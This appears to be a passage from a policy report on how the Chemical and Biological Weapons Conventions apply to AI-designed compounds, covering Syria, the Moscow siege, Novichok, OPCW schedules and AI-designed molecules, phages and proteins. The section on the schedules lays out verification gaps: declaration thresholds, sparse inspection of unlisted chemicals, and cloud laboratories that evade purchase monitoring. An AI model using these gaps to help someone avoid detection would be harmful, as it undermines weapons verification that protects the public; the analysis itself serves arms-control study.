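The team establishes facts, but it is up to the member states to rule that a state has broken the convention. In April 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's rights and privileges in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to The Trench. The vote concerned more than chlorine. The team had also blamed Syria in its first report for two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, and Syria had to resolve 19 outstanding issues in its declaration of its weapons programme, according to Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*. The new authorities who replaced the Assad government in December 2024 gave the team full access for the Kafr Zeita investigation. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus, as Eyon (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. In November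 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The Syrian attacks show that using a chemical can breach the Convention even if the schedules don't list it, which matters for any newly invented compound. They are less helpful for cases where intent is missing, because whoever dropped the cylinders plainly had a purpose.

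### The Moscow theatre siege

Russia arguably had a permitted purpose when it used a chemical aerosol in Moscow in 2002. On 26 October, special forces released the aerosol into the Dubrovka theatre, where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and then stormed the building. The gunmen and more than 120 hostages died. The Russian government acknowledged that the aerosol contained compounds related to the painkiller fentanyl but refused to reveal the exact composition, according to Fox Business' *Lethal chemical now used as a drug haunts theater hostages*. British government scientists later tested survivors' clothing and urine and found two anaesthetics, carfentanil and remifentanil. Their paper, *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012), attributes 125 deaths to the aerosol combined with inadequate medical care.

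Freeing hostages is law enforcement in any ordinary sense, and the convention does not define the term. The 1994 editorial warned about this gap eight years before the siege: "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" It traces the vague wording to the last weeks of the negotiations. Some governments wanted room for disabling chemicals beyond those police forces customarily used, while others wanted to limit the exemption to domestic policing. One government had to protect its practice of executing prisoners with poison. Facing an August 1992 deadline, the negotiators settled on a text they could all accept. CBW Events, in its report on a later OPCW conference, similarly remarks that the treaty's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident".

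States must disclose the names of the chemicals they keep for riot control, but the convention does not require this for other law-enforcement chemicals. The only express limit is that the police may not use chemicals from Schedule 1, the strictest of the three lists. So Russia would have had a good defence if the first half of the exception were the whole test.

The dispute is therefore about whether an aerosol of strong anaesthetics is a type of chemical consistent with law enforcement. Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed that only riot control agents and poisons for court-ordered executions meet that test. Their non-binding proposal would rule out the Moscow gas, because the effects of a riot control agent, by definition, disappear soon after exposure ends.

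The European Court of Human Rights examined the siege under human rights law, not the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a passage reproduced in DIPublico's *Important Cases Against Russia before the European Court*, the judges called the gas potentially dangerous for an ordinary person and "potentially fatal for a weakened person". They did not decide whether the gas was lethal force or a non-lethal weapon.

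### The decision of 2021

On 1 December 2021, OPCW member states decided that the "aerosolised use" of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) gives the reasons. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and it has to work fast, so the margin between a dose that disables and a dose that kills can be very small. An anaesthetist, by contrast, adjusts the dose to one patient and monitors that patient's breathing. The OPCW's scientific advisers had also concluded that these chemicals are not riot control agents, because they act mainly on the central nervous system and their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. The member states then recalled that the types and quantities of chemicals must fit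 the purpose, including when that purpose is law enforcement.

The decision does not affect medical or other permitted uses of the same chemicals. It is based on the science of the time, which the advisers must keep under review.

The proposal had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021). Switzerland, one of the governments behind it, asked for a roll-call vote because years of discussion had not produced consensus, according to its statement (OPCW, 2022). The *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (OPCW, 2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against, and India, Pakistan and South Africa abstained. Decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, so the proposal passed easily.

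Russia's representative, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. The Russian news agency TASS quotes him as saying that there are about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. His objection repeats the old demand for a list, and it is mistaken because the decision does not affect farming or medicine. Because the decision has no list, it already covers an anaesthetic invented next year if the police want to spray it.

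Russia's other objection is stronger. In a second TASS report, a Russian diplomat maintains that a decision without consensus has no "legal or practical meaning". The decision does have practical meaning, because 85 governments have publicly committed themselves to an interpretation. But the consensus declarations on the Biological Weapons Convention carry weight because all the parties agreed to them, and a majority vote lacks that agreement. Even South Korea, which voted in favour, described the decision as a common understanding that creates no obligations, according to Quinn's summary.

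Slides by the biological weapons specialist Dando (2020) quote an earlier Russian paper in favor of defining the main terms and amending Article II. That would have been legally clearer, but a single negative vote can block an amendment to the treaty's articles, so any of the states that wanted the exemption kept vague could have stopped it.

### Toxins and invented proteins

Some poisons fall under both conventions. Botulinum toxin, which Iraq put into bombs, is a toxin under the Biological Weapons Convention. It is also a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it can kill by its chemical action on the body, even though it comes from a bacterium. Perry Robinson and Meselson confirm the overlap in their summary of the chemical treaty and add that the newer treaty leaves obligations under the older one intact.

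A state that belongs to both conventions must therefore satisfy both tests, which differ. The chemical treaty expressly lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The biological treaty allows only "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and it is debatable whether knocking out a hostage-taker is a peaceful purpose. A police force that wanted a disabling toxin might be able to justify it under the chemical treaty but not the biological one. The overlap between the treaties is useful for verification, since only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Pearson's workshop in 2002 already counted drug factories that could make toxins and peptides (short chains of the same building blocks as proteins) among the risks to the convention.

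If an AI system designed a poisonous protein unlike anything in nature and a laboratory made it, it is unclear whether the protein would be a toxin under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", but this phrase applies only to something that is already a toxin. In ordinary usage, a toxin is a poison made by an organism, and no organism makes this protein. The 1986 review conference extended the treaty to synthetic analogues of toxins, but an entirely new protein has no original toxin to be an analogue of. If the word "toxin" were stretched to cover every artificial poison, it would include sarin, and the distinction between chemical weapons and toxins would disappear.

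The protein probably still counts as a toxin. The 1986 declaration covers "artificially created" toxins as well as synthetic analogues, which suggests that an artificial toxin need not be a copy of a natural one. Living things also make proteins but not sarin, so counting the protein as a toxin would not extend the term to every industrial poison. If the laboratory grows the protein in modified bacteria, the bacteria are themselves altered biological agents. But no review conference has addressed a protein without a natural model, and a state could argue in good faith that such a protein is not a toxin.

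Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the argument would not help that state. The protein is a chemical, and its size and biological nature do not exclude it, since ricin, also a protein, is on Schedule 1. If the protein can kill or disable people or animals by its chemical action, it is a toxic chemical, whoever or whatever designed it. It is then a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the amount is consistent with that purpose.

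This second route fails in one case, because a protein that destroys wheat but harms no person or animal is not a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a laboratory synthesises the protein without living cells, only the Biological Weapons Convention could apply, and whether it does would depend on whether an invented poison can be a toxin.

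## The lists of chemicals and what they leave unmonitored

A poison can be a chemical weapon without appearing on any list, as the chlorine attacks in Syria showed. Yet the OPCW's routine work depends largely on the convention's three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. A compound can therefore be banned without being monitored. This is especially likely for compounds that AI systems design, because the negotiators could list only the kinds of chemicals they already knew about.

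The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans separately from the chemicals it monitors. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "identify chemicals for the application of verification measures" and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

### How a chemical gets onto a schedule

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no permitted use and that have been developed or used as weapons or otherwise pose a high risk. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used as weapons in the First World War. All three schedules also include precursors.

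Member states must consider these criteria, but they do not have to list every chemical that meets them. Chlorine seems to qualify for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in large amounts, but it has never been listed.

Under one of the criteria for Schedule 1, a chemical may qualify if its structure is closely related to that of a listed poison and it "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties". Governments could therefore list a compound designed by software based on its predicted properties, before anyone has made or tested it.

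### Declarations, inspections and thresholds

The Schedule 1 rules restrict production as well as requiring reports. Under *Verification Annex Part VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a member state may make or keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never hold more than one tonne of them in total. The types and quantities must be strictly limited to what "can be justified" for those purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention has similar wording, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors apply it. At research and protective facilities, they check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's growth media with the needs of its hospitals.

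Each state may have one main production facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. A second facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. The OPCW inspects all of these. But a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, for research or medicine does not have to declare anything or admit routine inspectors.

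For chemicals with more peaceful uses, the thresholds are higher.

| Category | States must declare a site above | Routine inspections begin above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams a year at research, medical and pharmaceutical facilities; any amount at the main and protective facilities | No further threshold |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
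| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

Inspections also become less thorough further down the table. For a Schedule 2 plant, *Verification Annex Part VII* requires at least 48 hours' notice, allows inspectors to stay for 96 hours, and gives them access to records that could show whether anyone has diverted the chemical. The company must also declare the purposes for which it makes or uses the chemical. For a Schedule 3 plant, *Verification Annex Part VIII* requires at least 120 hours' notice to the state, normally limits the visit to 24 hours, and allows inspectors to see records only if the state agrees that this would help.

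Only the last row of the table applies to factories making unlisted chemicals. In guidance for companies, the UK government (2016) explains that such plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". Zanetti raised the same worry about chemical factories in 1925. The thresholds are still in force. On its *Chemical Weapons Convention* page, the US Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that will make less than 200 tonnes in 2026 to file a form by 14 December if they want to avoid a possible inspection.

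*Verification Annex Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets light requirements for these plants. A state reports the owner, the location, the main activities and a rough range for the output, but does not have to name the chemicals. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The OPCW chooses which sites to inspect partly at random. Each year, it may inspect these plants and Schedule 3 plants in a state a combined total of 20 times, or three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such sites would therefore have at most eight inspections a year.

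When inspectors do arrive, their particular aim is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. They may take samples, but only to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. So inspectors rely on the lists to decide what to look for, even in this part of the system, which exists to cover unlisted chemicals.

### Listing chemicals that nobody has made

Some entries name a single chemical, while others name a family. A family entry specifies a fixed core and several positions that different groups of atoms can fill. Under the annex, every possible combination counts as listed unless it is expressly exempt. A family with three positions and ten options for each would cover a thousand molecules, even if no chemist had ever made them.

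*Emerging Technologies in Chemical Threat Reduction* (Meyle and Wilson, 2025) reports that the schedules name 63 specific chemicals, but that the OPCW's database contains 34,254 chemicals from the families the schedules also cover. Even that is a small fraction of the molecules those families could include. Member states declared only 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024). Most of the chemicals in the database have therefore never appeared in a declaration, and many may never have been made.

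A new molecule that an AI system proposes may therefore already be on Schedule 1. If it is, the limits on purpose and quantity will apply as soon as a laboratory makes it, without any new decision by governments.

However, someone has to notice that the molecule belongs to a family. Meyle and Wilson observe that a trained chemist might recognise the common pattern but an average border officer probably would not, especially since one chemical can have many names. They describe a project of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, to build software that automatically matches chemicals to the families. A molecule outside the pattern is not listed, even if its effects are very similar.

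### Novichok

The Novichoks, a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, are the best test of what listing a chemical adds. They were not on any of the convention's schedules when it entered into force in 1997.

In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The poison also injured a police officer, Nick Bailey. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) recounts how Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle in late June. Sturgess sprayed some of the contents on her wrists, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later, but Rowley survived.

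The Novichok poison was a chemical weapon even while it was not on a schedule. It could kill by its chemical action on the body, and assassination is not one of the four permitted purposes. A state that had kept Novichoks as weapons would already have had to declare and destroy them, because that duty follows from the definition of a chemical weapon, not from the schedules. But a laboratory studying them for defence did not have to declare the work under the rules for Schedule 1.

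Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed closing this gap by adding Novichoks to Schedule 1. The procedure for such changes, in Article XV of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, is easier than the one for amending the articles themselves. It has these steps:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The executive council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that member states adopt or reject it.
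3. Member states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation takes effect.
4. If a state objects, the conference of all member states decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if there is no consensus.
5. An approved change normally enters into force 180 days after the director-general notifies member states.

Even without an objection, a change can take about a year if everyone uses the full time allowed. The Novichok amendment took longer. The director-general finished evaluating the joint proposal on 14 December 2018, and the council recommended it a month later. But Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the attack, objected and proposed additions of its own. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after other states accepted its alternative proposal.

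The conference approved both proposals on 27 November 2019. They added two families of Novichoks, one individual Novichok, and a group of other nerve agents known as carbamates. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty entered into force. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the director-general notified member states on 10 December, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. That was 27 months after the attack in Salisbury and nearly 18 months after the first evaluation.

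According to the same guidance, listing meant that from 7 June states had to notify the OPCW before transferring the newly listed chemicals to one another. States also had until 2 October 2020 to declare any undeclared facility that was already working with these chemicals and planned to continue in 2021. Inspectors would then visit the facility. Listing did not change the legality of the attack in Salisbury, because the ban had applied all along.

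Listing the poison would probably not have prevented the attack either. A small perfume bottle holds less than 100 grams, which is below the declaration threshold for a research laboratory, and a government planning a secret assassination would be very unlikely to declare the poison anyway. Declarations are more useful for monitoring facilities that operate openly and for exposing those whose accounts do not match what inspectors find.

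The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, about two months after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reports that the OPCW found the substance resembled chemicals on Schedule 1 but was not among the new additions. Two years of diplomacy about one class of poisons had missed a member of that class that somebody could make and use, though the purpose test covered it without any amendment. The poisoner was not necessarily trying to evade the list, since the agent may have been older than the amendment.

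### What changes when software proposes the compounds

The Novichoks were a known problem because chemists had made them and one had already killed someone, but AI-assisted design could produce dangerous compounds with no such history. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers, says that known chemical warfare agents may have thousands of close chemical relatives, or analogues, that could be about as deadly and yet escape today's controls. It also warns that the schedules may not explicitly cover future threats.

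These thousands of analogues are only possible weapons. A predicted poison may turn out to be unstable, impossible to make, or much less toxic than expected. But if even a few were as dangerous as the advisers fear, listing each one only after somebody had used it would be a poor way to monitor them.

Suppose a company's research laboratory makes two kilograms of a new, highly toxic organic compound that an AI system proposed and that belongs to no listed family. If the compound were in Schedule 1, the state would have to declare the laboratory, because two kilograms is far above the 100-gram threshold. The rules for unlisted organic chemicals, however, begin to apply only at 30 or 200 tonnes. If the laboratory shares a site with a large factory, inspectors might visit the site, but they would concentrate on the factory and test for scheduled chemicals. They would probably leave without knowing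 that the compound existed unless the company or its government told them about it.

The compound would still be subject to the ban, and whether it was lawful would depend on its purpose. But the OPCW would have no record of it, whether it was a medicine in development or a chemical weapon.

The convention has other ways to find such a compound, but all of them require someone to suspect something first. A member state may demand a challenge inspection whether or not a listed chemical is involved. The OPCW's secretariat cannot. Perry Robinson and Meselson explain that it may start inspections only at declared sites, though it must report any doubts about compliance to the executive council. They add that governments may have to keep a general watch over unlisted chemicals at home, since each has promised to ensure that toxic chemicals within its jurisdiction are used only for permitted purposes.

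Authorities often become suspicious because of what somebody has bought, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. The OPCW's advisers expect monitoring purchases to work less well when a customer can combine AI design tools with a laboratory that carries out experiments on request. The customer then never handles the materials or the equipment, so monitoring based on purchases "may provide only a partial picture".

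### Would longer lists help?

The argument for listing more chemicals is that the purpose test gives inspectors very little to do before a crime takes place. Once a chemical is on Schedule 1, governments have to account for facilities that make more than small research quantities, and inspectors can test for it at ordinary chemical plants. A new entry can also lead to domestic controls, because legislators have to examine how national law treats scheduled chemicals. For reasons like these, *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (2021) urged states to support updating the schedules to deal with Novichoks. The Navalny case strengthens the argument for listing wider families of chemicals, because a narrow entry leaves out close relatives of the poisons it names.

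But every entry has to identify its chemicals precisely enough for companies and customs officers to recognise them, so a would-be poisoner can also learn from it which chemicals governments consider useful as weapons. This matters little for a chemical like sarin, which is already well known. It would matter more for an unknown compound generated by an AI system, since the entry might be the first public announcement that such a weapon was possible. An entry for a broad family of chemicals does not reveal which members are the most dangerous, but it is also more likely to include harmless compounds and future medicines.

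States already struggle to account for the chemicals on the existing lists. Meyle and Wilson report inconsistencies in more than half of states' annual declarations about imports and exports of chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Many of these inconsistencies result from honest mistakes. If states added thousands of predicted poisons to the schedules, officials would have to search for chemicals that nobody makes while still failing to reconcile their figures for chemicals that companies trade every day.

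Longer lists might also reinforce the belief that whatever is missing from them is allowed. In November 2019 ITV News ran the headline *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning*, and the Associated Press, in *Novichok, nerve agent used in Russian ex-spy poisoning* (2019), wrote that states had updated "their list of banned substances". Even Kimball, writing for an organisation that specialises in arms control, called it a list of banned chemicals. If only listed chemicals were banned, keeping Novichok as a weapon would have been legal in 2018. The mistake does little harm when a journalist makes it, but a chemist or an AI developer could check a new compound against the schedules, find nothing and wrongly assume that the convention does not apply.

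Wider families are probably worth having where states know that somebody has made or used an agent and can describe its close relatives. They are much less suitable for compounds that exist only as predictions, even though the criteria for Schedule 1 would allow governments to list some of these. The OPCW's advisers suggest that the secretariat itself explore using AI tools to map the chemicals around known warfare agents. If it kept the results confidential, it could prepare for new poisons without publicising them, and nobody could mistake its map for the limit of the ban. But a confidential map would not oblige any company to declare anything. Inspectors at ordinary chemical plants could not make much use of it either, because the present rules allow them to take samples only to look for scheduled chemicals.

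## What AI systems have designed so far

The OPCW's advisers are worried mainly about compounds that nobody has made. How the purpose test would apply to such designs depends partly on what AI systems have designed, how much of it has been physically made, and what the people running the systems intended.

These designs come from generative models, which developers train on many known examples until the models can reproduce the statistical patterns in them. The approach resembles the one behind chatbots, because scientists can write a molecule as a line of characters, a protein as a chain of letters that stand for its 20 kinds of building block, and a genome as a long sequence of four letters. The trained model generates new sequences that follow the same patterns. Other software often ranks these by predicting how each one would behave, for instance whether a molecule would be poisonous.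 The result is a structure or sequence that exists only as information, usually with a prediction about it. A laboratory has to make the molecule or virus before anyone can find out whether the prediction was right.

### Forty thousand predicted poisons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, which is still widely cited in writing about AI and chemical weapons. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that used a generative model to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory for protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect the two conventions. To prepare, the researchers used their software to look for poisons instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000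 molecules with high predicted toxicity, some with structures related to known warfare agents. The researchers did not synthesise any of them.

The researchers wanted to warn other scientists. They decided what the software should look for and chose to stop before anything reached a laboratory, but no person picked any particular molecule.

The study became famous for the figure of 40,000, which is a count of untested predictions. Some of the molecules are related to known warfare agents, which suggests that the search was not random but does not confirm the predictions for the unfamiliar molecules.

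The OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed the study in 2026 and concluded that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise people need to explore hazardous chemicals and identify possible targets for synthesis. The study supports this conclusion about finding candidates but provides no evidence about making them.

The 2022 study is now mostly of historical interest as a demonstration of what software can do. The advisers describe design tools as a normal and fast-growing part of industrial chemistry. Companies sell them by subscription or build them into their own systems, and chemists can run open-source versions on their own computers. Chemists now routinely use these tools to look for new molecules, usually for medicines or materials.

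### Sixteen viruses that kill bacteria

In biology, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* reports an experiment at Stanford University that went beyond listing predictions. Samuel King, a graduate student in bioengineering, led the project with Brian Hie, an assistant professor of chemical engineering who also works at the non-profit Arc Institute. King, Driscoll and colleagues released a first version of the paper in September 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026.

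Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. Scientists hope to use them as antibiotics, but bacteria can evolve resistance to a phage, as they do to ordinary drugs. Hie explains in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that bacteria would have more difficulty evolving resistance to a mixture of genetically different phages. The team therefore wanted new relatives of ΦX174, a well-known phage that attacks the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The phage's genome has about 5,400 letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome.

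The team generated thousands of candidate genomes and selected nearly 300. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers managed to make 285 of these, and 16, or about one in 18, produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria. The other 269 yielded no viable phage, though Stanford University's announcement calls the 16 "exceptional", which could give the impression that the rest were merely weaker.

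Some of the 16 new phages outcompeted ΦX174 in direct tests. A mixture of the new phages also overcame *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to ΦX174. CAS, a chemical information service, adds that a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do this. Electron microscopy confirmed that one of the new phages packages its DNA with an evolutionarily distant protein, so the designs were not just copies of ΦX174 with a few harmless mutations.

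The researchers' purpose was medical, and several facts support their account of it. They chose a template that infects only bacteria, they tested the results against *E. coli*, and the model had not been trained on viruses that could infect plants or animals.

People also made decisions at nearly every stage. They chose the template, King worked out which traits the genomes should have, and the team selected, made and tested the candidates. They left only the sequence entirely to the software. Hie says "We didn't add anything" and that they wanted the model to write each genome in one go.

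The team has also made Evo 2, the newer of its two models, free for anyone to download, so people who use it later may not share the team's medical purpose.

### How new are the "new viruses"?

In August 2026 the press reported that AI had produced viruses unknown in nature. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, called the work a landmark that could lead to new drugs but might also "pose immense danger to human health". These reports describe the 16 phages from Stanford, which had already been public for almost a year. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* explicitly connects the news to those phages. The first version of 2025 and the headlines of 2026 therefore count as one case, since they concern the same experiment.

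In Kovac's report, the danger is what others might do with the technique. The phages themselves are dangerous only to *E. coli*, according to Scientific American, and are more than 90 per cent similar to known phages. In a genome of about 5,400 letters, that allows up to roughly 500 differences.

Biologists disagree about how important this work is. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, professor of synthetic genomics at the University of Manchester, calls it an important milestone. He says AI has generated entire genomes that work in the laboratory for the first time, although they are relatively small. He thinks the models are starting to learn the design principles that evolution has left in genomes.

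In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with some academic background in phages, answers "Not really". The essay compares the model to one trained on many copies of Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. If that model is given the poem's opening and responds with another poem about a sailor and an albatross, it has shown that it has learned the *Rime*, but not that it can write poetry in general.

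A reviewer of the 2025 version on PREreview, a website where scientists comment on papers before journals publish them, admired the laboratory work but objected that the paper did not compare the model with explicit baselines. If simpler ways of altering ΦX174 would also give one working phage in 18, the AI contributed little. The mixture of natural phages that CAS mentions is a useful comparison for the treatment, but it does not show whether the AI designs phages better than simpler methods would.

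Cai and the sceptics are mostly judging different things. The genomes work, and they are new in the sense that nobody has found them in nature. But they do not show that a model can design a virus unlike any known one, and Hie himself lists "greater genetic novelty" among the biggest open questions. The dispute matters less for the Biological Weapons Convention than for biology, because the treaty covers altered agents as well as entirely new ones.

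### Proteins from a general-purpose model

The phages came from models that Hie and his colleagues had built for genomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes proteins designed by general-purpose models that also write prose and software. The GPT-6 models designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and by writing code. One laboratory experiment tested small proteins designed to bind, or attach, to a chosen target molecule. Another tested new sequences for three-dimensional protein structures. OpenAI also had the models redesign the parts of an antibody that bind to its target.

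The laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a news report in *Nature*.

OpenAI evidently wanted to show what its models can do in a field where scientists usually rely on specialised software. It set the tasks and arranged for laboratory tests. Humans played a smaller part in choosing what to test than at Stanford, because specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and select candidates. Finding out why one protein was tested and another was not might require looking at the output of several programs.

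These proteins are the nearest real counterpart to the invented poisonous protein whose status under the Biological Weapons Convention is uncertain, but they are still far from it. A drug or toxin usually has to do more than bind to its target. A protein may bind and have no effect, or it may break down in the body before it reaches the target. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that any of the proteins is harmful.

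A model that a company built to design phages has a fairly clear purpose. But a general-purpose model can draft a letter or design a protein, so anyone trying to determine the purpose of a particular protein has to look at what the user asked for and why.

### From a design to a working agent

The phage experiment gives some idea of how unreliable designs still are. The team had already reduced thousands of candidates to the few hundred that looked best, and 94 per cent of the genomes it then built did not work. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, describes computer-only tests as "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether improvements in them carry over to the real world.

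Someone still has to make an agent after AI has designed it. The OPCW's advisers say that the main barriers to making highly toxic chemicals have been access to starting materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning the skill that chemists acquire through years of solving problems at the bench. They think that AI tools already lower one of these barriers by helping to plan a synthesis and shortening the time it takes. But a plan does not provide the materials or the equipment, and a plan that looks sound may still fail in the laboratory.

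The cost of making DNA limits how many biological designs a team can try. Hie says this cost is still quite high, which is one reason King worked so hard to narrow down the candidates. CAS expects the problem to get worse with longer genomes, because the number of designs a laboratory must build and test rises far faster than the cost of computing. ΦX174 was an unusually easy place to start. Hie now hopes to move on to more complex DNA, possibly including small bacterial genomes, for microbes that make medicines or fuels. Even a very small bacterial genome is about a hundred times as long as ΦX174's.

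A low success rate is less reassuring when generative models can produce designs with little effort. If only one in a hundred of the 40,000 molecules from 2022 were both possible to make and as toxic as predicted, there would still be 400 poisons among them. Identifying those 400 would take a great deal of laboratory work, however.

Hie argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that tools like Evo 2 help people defend against natural pandemics and man-made threats. His argument is plausible for what an attacker could use today, but weaker as a forecast. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that future models might, with more training, suggest sequences that have not yet evolved, and he urges great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex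 life. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND says that experts do not have a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses is improving. Hie's argument also assumes an attacker who chooses between a natural pathogen and a designed one, so it does not apply to a harmful agent made unintentionally.

The Stanford phages and OpenAI's proteins physically exist, so a purpose test can apply to them in the ordinary way, and both have an obvious peaceful purpose. The 2022 molecules existed only as computer designs, which raises the separate question of whether designing a weapon can count as developing one.

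### Laboratories with fewer people

In all three projects, people told the software what kind of thing to design, and they arranged for any production that followed. This could change as laboratories automate the physical work. The OPCW's advisers describe two kinds of automated laboratory.

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers, who design them, send instructions through a website and get the data back. Robots at the provider's site do most of the handling, day and night. Customers include drug companies, biotechnology firms and researchers who lack the equipment. Public information about the industry is patchy, but a RAND paper of April 2025 identified 15 organisations that offer such services.

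In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments. It uses the results of one experiment to select the next, which robots then run, and the cycle can repeat many times without a person. The software may choose only the reaction conditions or, if the laboratory is connected to a design tool, the compound as well. The two kinds of laboratory can overlap, since some self-driving laboratories also accept work remotely.

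| | Conventional laboratory | Cloud laboratory | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Scientist | Remote customer | Scientist or remote customer |
| Who chooses the next experiment | Scientist | Remote customer, sometimes with AI tools | Software |
| Who handles the materials | Scientist or technician | Mostly the provider's robots | Mostly robots |

In March 2026 the advisers found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but they saw a market developing, with standard modules replacing machines built for single projects. They consider the long-term course hard to predict because it depends on costs, intellectual property and safety as well as technology.

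According to the same report, older software advised chemists on one step, such as which reaction to try, but newer AI systems "can now autonomously coordinate multiple stages of design, evaluation, and optimisation". They can also pursue a broad goal over a long period while trying several strategies in parallel. An autonomous AI system plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. With access to an automated laboratory, such a system can in principle turn a general instruction into a physical substance.

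Even then, somebody has set the goal, paid for the machines and supplied the starting materials. But there may be no step at which people look through the candidates and decide which ones to build, as King and his colleagues did. Without that step, a laboratory searching for a better solvent or painkiller could make a highly toxic compound before anyone knew the software had selected it. How soon anyone found out would depend on how often people checked the results.

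Automation can also leave better evidence of what happened. The advisers note that cloud and self-driving laboratories may keep digital audit trails, depending on how their operators design and run them. A complete trail would show what goal a person entered, which compounds the software selected, and when somebody first opened the results.

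## Whether a design on a computer counts as developing a weapon

The 40,000 molecules that a drug-discovery model proposed in 2022 existed only as computer files, so nobody could stockpile them or use them in an attack. But both conventions also forbid member states to "develop" weapons, and development begins before anyone has a finished product. If designing a poison on a computer counts as developing it, a state could break a treaty without making any of it. Neither treaty defines "develop" or lists research among the forbidden acts.

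### Research and development

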